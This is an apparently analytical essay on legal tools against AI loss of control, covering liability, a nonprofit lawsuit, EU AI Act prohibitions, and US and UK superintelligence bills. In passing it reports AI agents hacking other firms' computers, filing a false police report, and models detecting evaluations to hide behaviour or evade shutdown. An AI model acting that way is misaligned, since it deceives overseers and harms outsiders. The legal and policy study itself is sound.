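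Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a court filing by Irreplaceable Education Fund against Anthropic and other developers.

The United States faced a smaller version of this problem when private companies began to build nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy all the private insurance reasonably available, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. The Act limits the industry's liability to the total of these two layers, roughly $16 billion, and Congress has promised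 to decide how to respond to any harm beyond that. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' reactors. It also covers anyone who may be liable for an accident, including suppliers, so victims have less need to work out which company was to blame. That would be useful in Case D, where several firms' systems fail together. But the pool's $16 billion is less than 0.2% of $10 trillion, and operators have no financial reason to prevent harm above a liability cap. The United States also requires reactors to be licensed, so it does not rely on the pool for safety.

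In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes that no one could insure. He argues that courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster. The extra sum would reflect the disaster the developer risked. Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

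Suppose the invented developer has a near miss once every two years on average. Its expected harm from catastrophe is $10 billion a year, so a court would have to add $20 billion to the damages for each near miss. The developer could pay that, and would pay an average of $10 billion a year. If the precaution halved both the number of near misses and the chance of catastrophe, it would save the developer $5 billion a year, the same amount it would save society.

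The calculation depends on near misses and catastrophes having the same causes. If they don't, a developer could save money by preventing small, visible accidents while the larger danger remains. A catastrophe might also happen without a near miss first. The calculation also requires someone to estimate the 0.1%, and no one can yet calculate such a figure for a real model.

American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a break-in cost its victim $2 million, $20 billion in punitive damages would be 10,000 times the compensation. A legislature might do better to create a separate charge for dangerous incidents, payable to the state.

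### Asking a court to stop development

A judge can also forbid conduct before it does harm. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to do this in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that had sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in.

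California nonprofits are asking a court for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the developers from building or releasing any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing. The second would bar them from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Both orders would apply before any catastrophe and without proof that a particular new model was dangerous.

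No American statute forbids a company to build a more capable model, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A court can use it against anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, which makes it suitable for preventing harm. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
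- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the developers' conduct a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

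Much of the evidence from Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs concerns harm that has already happened. Besides the July break-in, they cite an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the developers' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These statements could help prove that the companies knew of a danger, though Amodei's figure covers more than loss of control.

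A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

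The plaintiffs will find it harder to persuade a judge to halt a whole industry. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but doubts that it justifies such an order. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. He points out that governments allow aircraft and medicines, though nobody can predict those with complete certainty either. That comparison also helps the plaintiffs, because manufacturers of both must satisfy a regulator before they sell anything. California judges sometimes decline claims under this law that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a claim seeking to freeze AI development clearly would.

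By 13 November no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would bind only the companies in the case, and developers elsewhere would be free to continue.

American states have asked courts for narrower orders, all against OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June over harm to children, and in September sought a temporary injunction against new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reports in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). That request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Claims Journal reports that eight other states sued in October, asking the court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would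 work much like a licence, except that a judge, not an expert regulator, would decide whether OpenAI had met the condition.

### How much of step 2 survives

If a ban applies only after a catastrophe, no one can enforce it if the catastrophe destroys the courts. And if the harm is far greater than the developer's wealth, the threat of damages is too weak a deterrent. A ban on creating the danger avoids both problems because a court can enforce it before anyone has died and while the developer is still solvent.

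Ordinary liability may be enough for Case B, in which an agent breaks into another firm's computers to finish a routine task. The harm is small enough for the developer to pay for, although the victim still has to find out whose agent it was. In Case A, the law of attempt already lets the police act before the system works.

In case C, the hardest of the four, a routine upgrade has given a model the ability to evade shutdown, and no one has noticed. A regulator could fine the developer for failing to test the model, but not if the developer tested it competently and found nothing. An insurer would not know about the ability either, and there has been no near miss that could lead to punitive damages. The freeze that the nonprofits want would have prevented the upgrade if the new model was more capable overall, but it would also have prevented every harmless improvement. A more selective rule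 would require a way to recognise dangerous models in advance, which is impossible according to step 3 of the sceptic's argument.

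## Bans on what a system does: the EU's prohibited practices

Since 2 December 2026, no company may supply an AI system in the European Union if it foreseeably produces fake nude images of real people and lacks adequate safeguards. Enforcers don't have to prove that the company wanted such images, or wait for a victim to complain. The rule is an outcome ban on something the provider may never have intended, and the sceptic argues that such bans cannot work. It is the newest addition to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

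### How Article 5 works

The eight prohibitions on the original list have applied since February 2025. They include bans on systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, score people on their social behaviour, or infer the emotions of employees and pupils. Loss of control is not on the list, although the Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

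The prohibitions apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system commercially in the EU, whether or not customers pay and whether they download it or reach it online. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, or starts using its own, for the intended purpose. Use means any later use, including misuse. The Act calls the supplier the provider and the organisation that uses the system the deployer, and one company can be both. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

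The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Developers may therefore experiment in the laboratory with manipulative techniques that would be illegal in a product. This exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, such as trying facial recognition on a carnival crowd. It would probably have protected OpenAI in the July incident, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

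The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer that saves $2.5 billion a year by skipping a precaution, a 7% fine would cancel one year's saving if its turnover were about $36 billion. Authorities could not impose these fines until 2 August 2025, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are the highest in the Act.

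### Manipulation that no one intended

In the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, the ban on manipulation covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. The enacted version covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that negotiators broadened the ban and that it applies even when nobody intends to manipulate.

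An authority must still establish that the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. It must also show that the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have, and that this decision causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission takes the word "purposefully" to describe the technique, not the company's intent, so the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model may learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulation wins the approval of human raters. In the experiment described earlier, feedback similarly made a model more convincing but no more accurate.

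One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that a provider designs to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot urges some users to exercise hard without rest or water, and the provider could reasonably expect some of them to obey and have heart attacks. If the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, it breaks the law even though it wanted its users to be healthy.

The ban does not cover a system that manipulates people only incidentally if its provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is likely. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may also be lawful, especially if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive fields such as health. This standard is close to negligence in criminal law because it depends on how careful the provider was, whatever its intentions.

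The Commission expects the same care from providers of general-purpose systems. They must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be used that way by customers. They should build in safeguards, forbid such uses in their terms and explain what human oversight the system needs. The Commission asks for less when a use is illegal only in a particular setting. For example, using AI to read emotions is generally illegal in an office, but a provider may not know where a customer is using its model to do this. It can then rely mainly on its terms and instructions, but it must act if it learns of misuse.

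Manipulation is hard to prove, whoever is responsible. The authority has to show that a technique changed someone's decision and that the decision was likely to cause harm, and a transcript of the conversation may not prove either. The 2026 amendment is easier to enforce because it forbids content that an inspector can usually recognise by looking at it.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. When they posted a request under someone's picture, Grok replied in public with an altered version. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok, said that the chatbot was supposed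 to refuse illegal requests and that the company would fix any lapses. In January, xAI limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, and days later it said it had blocked edits that showed real people in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the prohibited practices, did not mention such images.

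The EU was already amending the AI Act, mainly to postpone and simplify some of its duties. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no new prohibition. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one to its negotiating position and the Parliament added an equivalent, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They had reached a provisional deal by 8 May, when the Law Society of Ireland reported it in *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. The Council approved it on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The amendment became law in July, but companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

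The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers two kinds of material. One is realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicts that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material, including material that is wholly synthetic. A provider breaks the ban if it supplies either of the following:

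- a system whose intended purpose is to make such material
- a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and which lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report

A deployer, who decides what to ask a system for, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material, so generating it by accident is not a violation. A provider, who can change the system for everyone, can break the ban without that intent.

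Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the amendment, called the result an "outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is true of apps made for the purpose, but a general-purpose image generator remains legal if its safeguards are good enough. The regulation's preamble also leaves providers free to develop the ability to generate and alter images. This weakens step 3 of the sceptic's argument, the claim that a rule cannot separate a general-purpose system's dangerous abilities from its useful ones. The amendment avoids the need to separate them by requiring the provider to control the system's output instead of restricting its abilities.

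The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. A filter cannot detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a system intended for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The required standard is less clear, because the article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, but under the preamble it can be enough to "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. No image generator refuses every time, so a court may have to decide what failure rate is too high.

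The ban also does not cover partly nude images that show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. In the Grok scandal that prompted the ban, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count of 3 million images included people in underwear and swimwear, so many of those images would probably remain legal under Article 5. The new prohibitions lack official guidance. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission's February 2025 guidelines do not cover them.

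The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for the largest companies. The amendment gives it sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large platforms. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order access to a system and impose the 7% fine. If a company refuses to comply, the office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

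### Four conditions for a workable outcome ban

A ban on sexual deepfakes can work because an inspector can test a system by typing what an abuser would type and looking at the result. Generating child abuse material is normally a crime even for a tester, so the preamble to the European Union's regulation says that the ban should not prevent legitimate compliance tests where national law allows them.

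The inspector can also reproduce the failures and count them. If the same request produces a forbidden image in 40 of 1,000 attempts, the provider cannot dismiss the result as a fluke, and repeating the tests later will show whether its fix worked. Outsiders can do some of this without the company's help, as the campaigners did with Grok.

Each failure can be traced to a system. Grok posted its images from its own account, and an inspector who generates an image knows which system made it. An anonymous image on a website is harder to trace, but the authority does not need such images to prove that a particular system breaks the rule.

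Finally, society survives the first failure. The person in the image may suffer lasting harm, but the courts still work, the provider can improve its filters, and legislators can amend the rule if it misses something. The ban relies on this ability to respond, because it requires providers to correct misuse after it comes to light.

Cases B and C meet only some of these conditions. Loss of control in the strict sense, where people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all, meets hardly any.

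| Condition | Sexual deepfakes | Case B: an agent breaks into another firm's computers | Case C: an upgraded model could evade shutdown but never has | Loss of control in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can test for it | Yes | Largely, on a mock network | Only if the model reveals the ability | Only for warning signs |
| Failures can be repeated and counted | Yes | Yes, unless they are very rare | Not while tests find nothing | No |
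| Each failure is attributable to a system | Usually | Yes, but perhaps only after a delay | No failure has occurred | Perhaps, but too late to help |
| Society survives the first failure | Yes | Almost always | Depends on what the model does next | Perhaps not |

### A similar ban for agents

Article 5 does not currently cover Case B, because hacking is not on its list of prohibited practices. The manipulation ban might apply if the agent tricked an employee into revealing a password, since the Commission accepts that the objective of deceiving someone can be the system's own. It would not apply if the agent only exploited a software flaw, because that deceives no one in this sense.

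Legislators could adapt the wording on deepfakes to forbid anyone to supply an agent for which breaking into other people's computers is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless it has adequate safeguards. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that such break-ins were unforeseeable. Inspectors could give the agent ordinary office tasks on a mock network where the quickest solution is to break into somebody else's server, and count how often the agent does so.

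This counting has limits. Under a standard statistical rule, if an agent completes *n* independent trials without a break-in, an inspector can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials to show that the agent breaks in less than once in 10,000 tasks. A computer can run that many, but an agent that breaks in once per 10,000 tasks and performs a billion tasks a year would still cause 100,000 break-ins a year. To rule out a disaster that happens once in a billion tasks, the inspector would need about 3 billion clean trials. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in trials as at work, and current models can often tell trials from real work.

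Enforcing a ban on what agents do would require better records than enforcing a ban on images. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it in July, and OpenAI might never have connected the agents to the attack if the records had been poorer. Legislators could require developers to log what their agents do and to make the agents identifiable to the systems they contact.

A ban covering agents would also have to apply earlier. Article 5 applies once a company supplies or uses a system. That makes sense for an image generator, whose fake nudes of strangers cannot reach the public while it stays in the laboratory. But an agent can harm outsiders during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and the agent that attacked OpenAI's internal software over a spreadsheet in May was still in training. A rule for agents that kept the AI Act's exclusion for research would cover neither incident.

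### Hidden abilities

The passage in the European Commission's guidelines most relevant to Case C is an example of deception. A system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this "particularly dangerous" because it defeats human oversight, and considers that the manipulation ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. On that reading, the people deceived could include the evaluators, who approve a system they would otherwise have rejected.

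The model in Case C may not have done anything like this. It can evade shutdown but has never tried, and an unused ability is not a technique that a system deploys. If the model did conceal its ability during tests, the ban might apply, but the authority would have to detect the concealment with the same kind of test that had already failed to reveal the ability.

A rule modelled on the deepfake ban would be hard to apply to the same facts. Once one developer reports that a routine upgrade has produced this ability, every other developer can foresee it. But a prosecutor would also have to show that the outcome was reproducible, which is impossible if no test has yet produced it. Such a rule would therefore work only for known ways of evading shutdown.

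In Case D, where several firms' systems cause a failure together, an inspector who tested each system alone might find nothing wrong with any of them. Case A is easier in principle, because a ban on systems intended to seize power would apply whatever safeguards the developer had added. Article 5 contains no such ban, though the Act's definition of "putting into service" would at least cover a developer in the EU that used its own system without ever selling it.

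The last condition is decisive for loss of control in the strict sense, because a provider cannot correct its safeguards if the first failure makes correction impossible. Inspectors could still test for warning signs, such as attempts to disable monitoring or to copy the model to an outside server. A law forbidding systems that show these signs would be a precursor ban, and its success would depend on whether the signs reliably appear before control is lost.

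### American bans on unreasonable risk

The legislatures of California and New York tried a broader approach. They voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but did not name a behaviour that inspectors could look for.

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered only models that were very expensive to train, and it barred developers from releasing one if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.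 This wording avoided the difficulty that an AI system cannot commit a crime.

The bill's financial penalties were weaker than its prohibition. The state could seek the largest penalties, which depended on the cost of training the model, only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

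The rule would have been hard to apply even without that flaw. Under the EU's amendment, an inspector checks what a system produces on request. Under SB 1047, a judge would have had to decide whether the risk of an unprecedented disaster was unreasonable, with no failures to count and no agreed way to estimate the odds. SB 1047's broader wording has the advantage of covering dangers that nobody has thought to list. In Case C, the developer could have broken the rule without knowing about the model's ability, because the prohibition depended on the risk, not on what the developer knew. But the state could not have proved a risk that no one had detected.

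New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It barred large developers from deploying any of the most advanced models if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

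Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, a law California had adopted that September. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the duties to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

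SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, described as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must explain how they assess and manage that risk, and must not make misleading statements about it. But a developer that describes the danger honestly and follows its own published plan does not break California's law by releasing the model, and will not break New York's.

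## Bans on steps towards superintelligence: the American and British bills

California and New York first tried to forbid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe without naming the steps that lead to one. Two bills introduced in September 2026, one in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament, would forbid particular steps as well as the final result. They directly test step 3 of the sceptic's argument, which holds that no rule can forbid what comes before loss of control without also forbidding useful abilities.

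The demand behind both bills reached a wide public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Apart from a short preamble, the Statement is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. They could agree partly because the Statement left others to decide what a law should forbid when the system in question doesn't exist yet.

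### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced his bill on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the full text, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), on 23 September. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

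The Act would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, summarises the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. A system that met either definition would be banned, even if it was highly capable but harmless, or dangerous but poor at most tasks.

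The first definition was originally wider. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. His remark might have been enough to outlaw the model under a ban on matching human performance. The later text covers only systems that do better than people, but which systems qualify still depends heavily on which people they are compared with. For example, a model can beat an average adult at most written tasks but lose to a specialist at each of them.

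The second definition is harder to apply, because no inspector can ask a system to disempower humanity and watch what happens. The Act therefore also bans systems for traits they might show earlier. Del Schlangen of the libertarian magazine Reason explains that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the capacity to:

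- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The last three come from Casar's description of the bill in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the listed traits, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. The ban on funding covers investors, and the ban on possession covers anyone who has downloaded such a model to their own machine. In July, Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack on their company with a freely downloadable model. If that model was good enough at hacking to have one of the listed traits, they would have broken this law by using it. But the wide wording closes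 the gap that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act leaves for laboratories, since a developer could not keep a banned system for internal research.

A separate clause pauses work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that number. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, Congress could prolong it by underfunding the department, or a president could do so by delaying the appointment of its leaders, without any vote to extend it.

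After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. For these systems, the Act would work like a licensing law. The ban on precursor traits is stricter because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how well its developer can contain it.

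Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors' early summary compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who knew that a training run might produce a banned trait, and went ahead without good reason, could therefore go to prison even if they hoped the trait would not appear.

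### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, a day after the campaign group ControlAI published it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law without government support. Sobel argues that it will still force the government to confront the threat.

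The section numbers below are from ControlAI's draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition of superintelligence in the bill as introduced, which is the same as the draft's except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The law firm's summary of the offences and of the government's duty to seek a treaty also matches the draft.

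Section 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, so a system that outperformed every living scientist would be legal if it could not do this, while a narrow hacking tool that could paralyse the police might be illegal. This definition is closer to what people fear than a comparison with human ability, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a system could do to the state before it had done it. The draft therefore adds controls on three kinds of precursor.

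| Precursor | What the draft lists | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and, where known, for what | A proportionate civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons | Developers must take prescribed precautions against improving them | A fine set by regulations |
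| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | No one may intentionally engage in it | Life imprisonment, or for a company a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The minister responsible could add to each list. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. A model that helps a burglar write a convincing letter would not qualify, but one that plans the fraud and hires the burglar might.

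Section 7 creates the main offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for an individual. One of the two ways to commit it is to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Activities designed to facilitate development include any designed to produce a "material improvement" in a listed skill. For example, a security company might train an agent to break into systems by itself so that banks can test their defences. The company may have no interest in superintelligence, but it would have set out to improve a listed skill. It could not argue in its defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, because the section rules that out.

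The other way to commit the offence is through "reckless disregard", which section 8 defines. The person's activities must have carried a substantial risk that they could develop superintelligence or facilitate it. The person must also have failed to give that risk due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. English criminal law normally calls a defendant reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Section 8 also covers a developer who never thought about the risk, so it comes close to punishing negligence with a life sentence.

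Two provisions make the case easier to prove. First, the court must presume that the risk was substantial if the activities resulted in, or were materially connected with, a material improvement in a listed skill. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful. Second, a developer's breach of the rules on precautions establishes reckless disregard if the breach was connected with the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court must also consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. OpenAI's staff received several such warnings before the July break-in.

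Section 13 tells developers what to do, which an outcome ban cannot. The minister must prescribe precautions that include filtering training data, making sure that training does not reward the listed skills, and managing other abilities that could carry over into them. Before making these rules, the minister must show Parliament how each precaution is supposed to reduce the risk and why the rules go no further than necessary, and must review that reasoning at least every six months. A developer who ignores the rules without a reasonable excuse commits a separate offence. (The draft's penalty clause contains a slip here. It refers to subsection 7, which concerns the minister's reviews, when the offence is in subsection 9.)

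Section 23 of the British bill would require the minister, within six months of the bill becoming law, to create a scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting "accidental or unintended occurrences". Protection would depend on showing that the developer had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. NASA's scheme for pilots is more generous, because a pilot's protection depends mainly on the mistake being inadvertent. A careless AI developer who produced a dangerous system by accident would have little to gain from reporting it under the British scheme, even though a regulator would most want to hear about that kind of accident.

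Section 29 lets the minister order a developer to stop or change what it is doing if a listed skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The order can last for six months, and the minister can renew it after explaining why to Parliament. Disobeying the order is a crime, but the minister can issue it without proving intent, recklessness or breach. This is a good answer to the sceptic's worry about outcomes nobody chose, since the state has to find fault only if it wants to punish someone. Two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a similar power in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it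 considers too dangerous.

### The four cases under both bills

In Case A, where a developer builds a system to seize power, both bills apply long before the system works. The British definition fits this developer almost exactly, and the British prohibition also binds the Crown, so a government laboratory would not be exempt. Under the American Act, a system designed to take over one country might fall short of disempowering humanity, but its developer would almost certainly have to give it some of the listed traits during development, such as the ability to deceive people.

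The two bills differ most over Case B, in which an agent breaks into another firm's computers to finish an ordinary task. The American Act would make the agent illegal because it can hack, whether or not it ever does. To convict the developer of a reckless violation, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer was aware of a risk that the agent could hack. That is much easier than showing that someone foresaw or intended a particular break-in, which is the obstacle under American hacking law.

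ControlAI's draft does not make it an offence to let an agent break into a computer. A prosecution might succeed if the developer had tried to improve the agent's hacking during training or had neglected the precautions, but there would probably be no crime if the developer had followed every rule and the skill had appeared anyway. The minister could not easily use an emergency order, because one break-in over a spreadsheet poses little threat to national security.

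Case C concerns a routine upgrade that can evade shutdown but has never done so. The American pause would stop the upgrade if its training passed the threshold. The pause applies to every advanced system, so nobody would need to know what the upgrade can do. The ban on traits might not help. The sponsors' early summary says the department should have dangerous capabilities removed, including subverting shutdown commands, and a model might evade shutdown by deceiving people or altering its own functions. But the Act covers systems that display a trait, which this model has not done. Even if a court decided that a hidden capacity was enough, a developer who had tested carefully and found none would not be reckless.

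The British draft has a more surprising gap, because it does not list evading shutdown among its four skills, or count the engineers who would normally shut a model down among the "relevant human authorities" in section 3. A model that could escape its own developer, but not the police or the army, would not be superintelligent under the draft. The minister also could not issue an emergency order based on that ability alone without first adding it to the list of skills. However, an upgrade that made the model better at most things would probably also have improved its hacking, so a prosecutor might still be able to rely on the presumption of substantial risk.

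The draft also has a useful provision for finding hidden abilities. Inspectors may test a system without letting its developer watch, and may forbid the developer from keeping details of the test. This would stop developers from training a model to pass, though the model could still recognise the test by itself.

Neither bill would do much in Case D, where several firms' systems cause a failure together. The American pause would stop only the systems above its threshold, so it would not prevent a failure caused by systems that were all below it. The listed traits describe a single system, so they would not cover a group of agents that could do together what none of them could do alone. The British bill does mention capabilities that aggregate or coalesce, but only as a subject for the government's annual report on international risks.

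### Existing models already have the traits

Schlangen objects mainly that the American Act would outlaw products that companies already sell. In a press release introducing the Act, its sponsors said that today's models could get round restrictions to hack into computers and could "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the sponsors' own list of forbidden traits.

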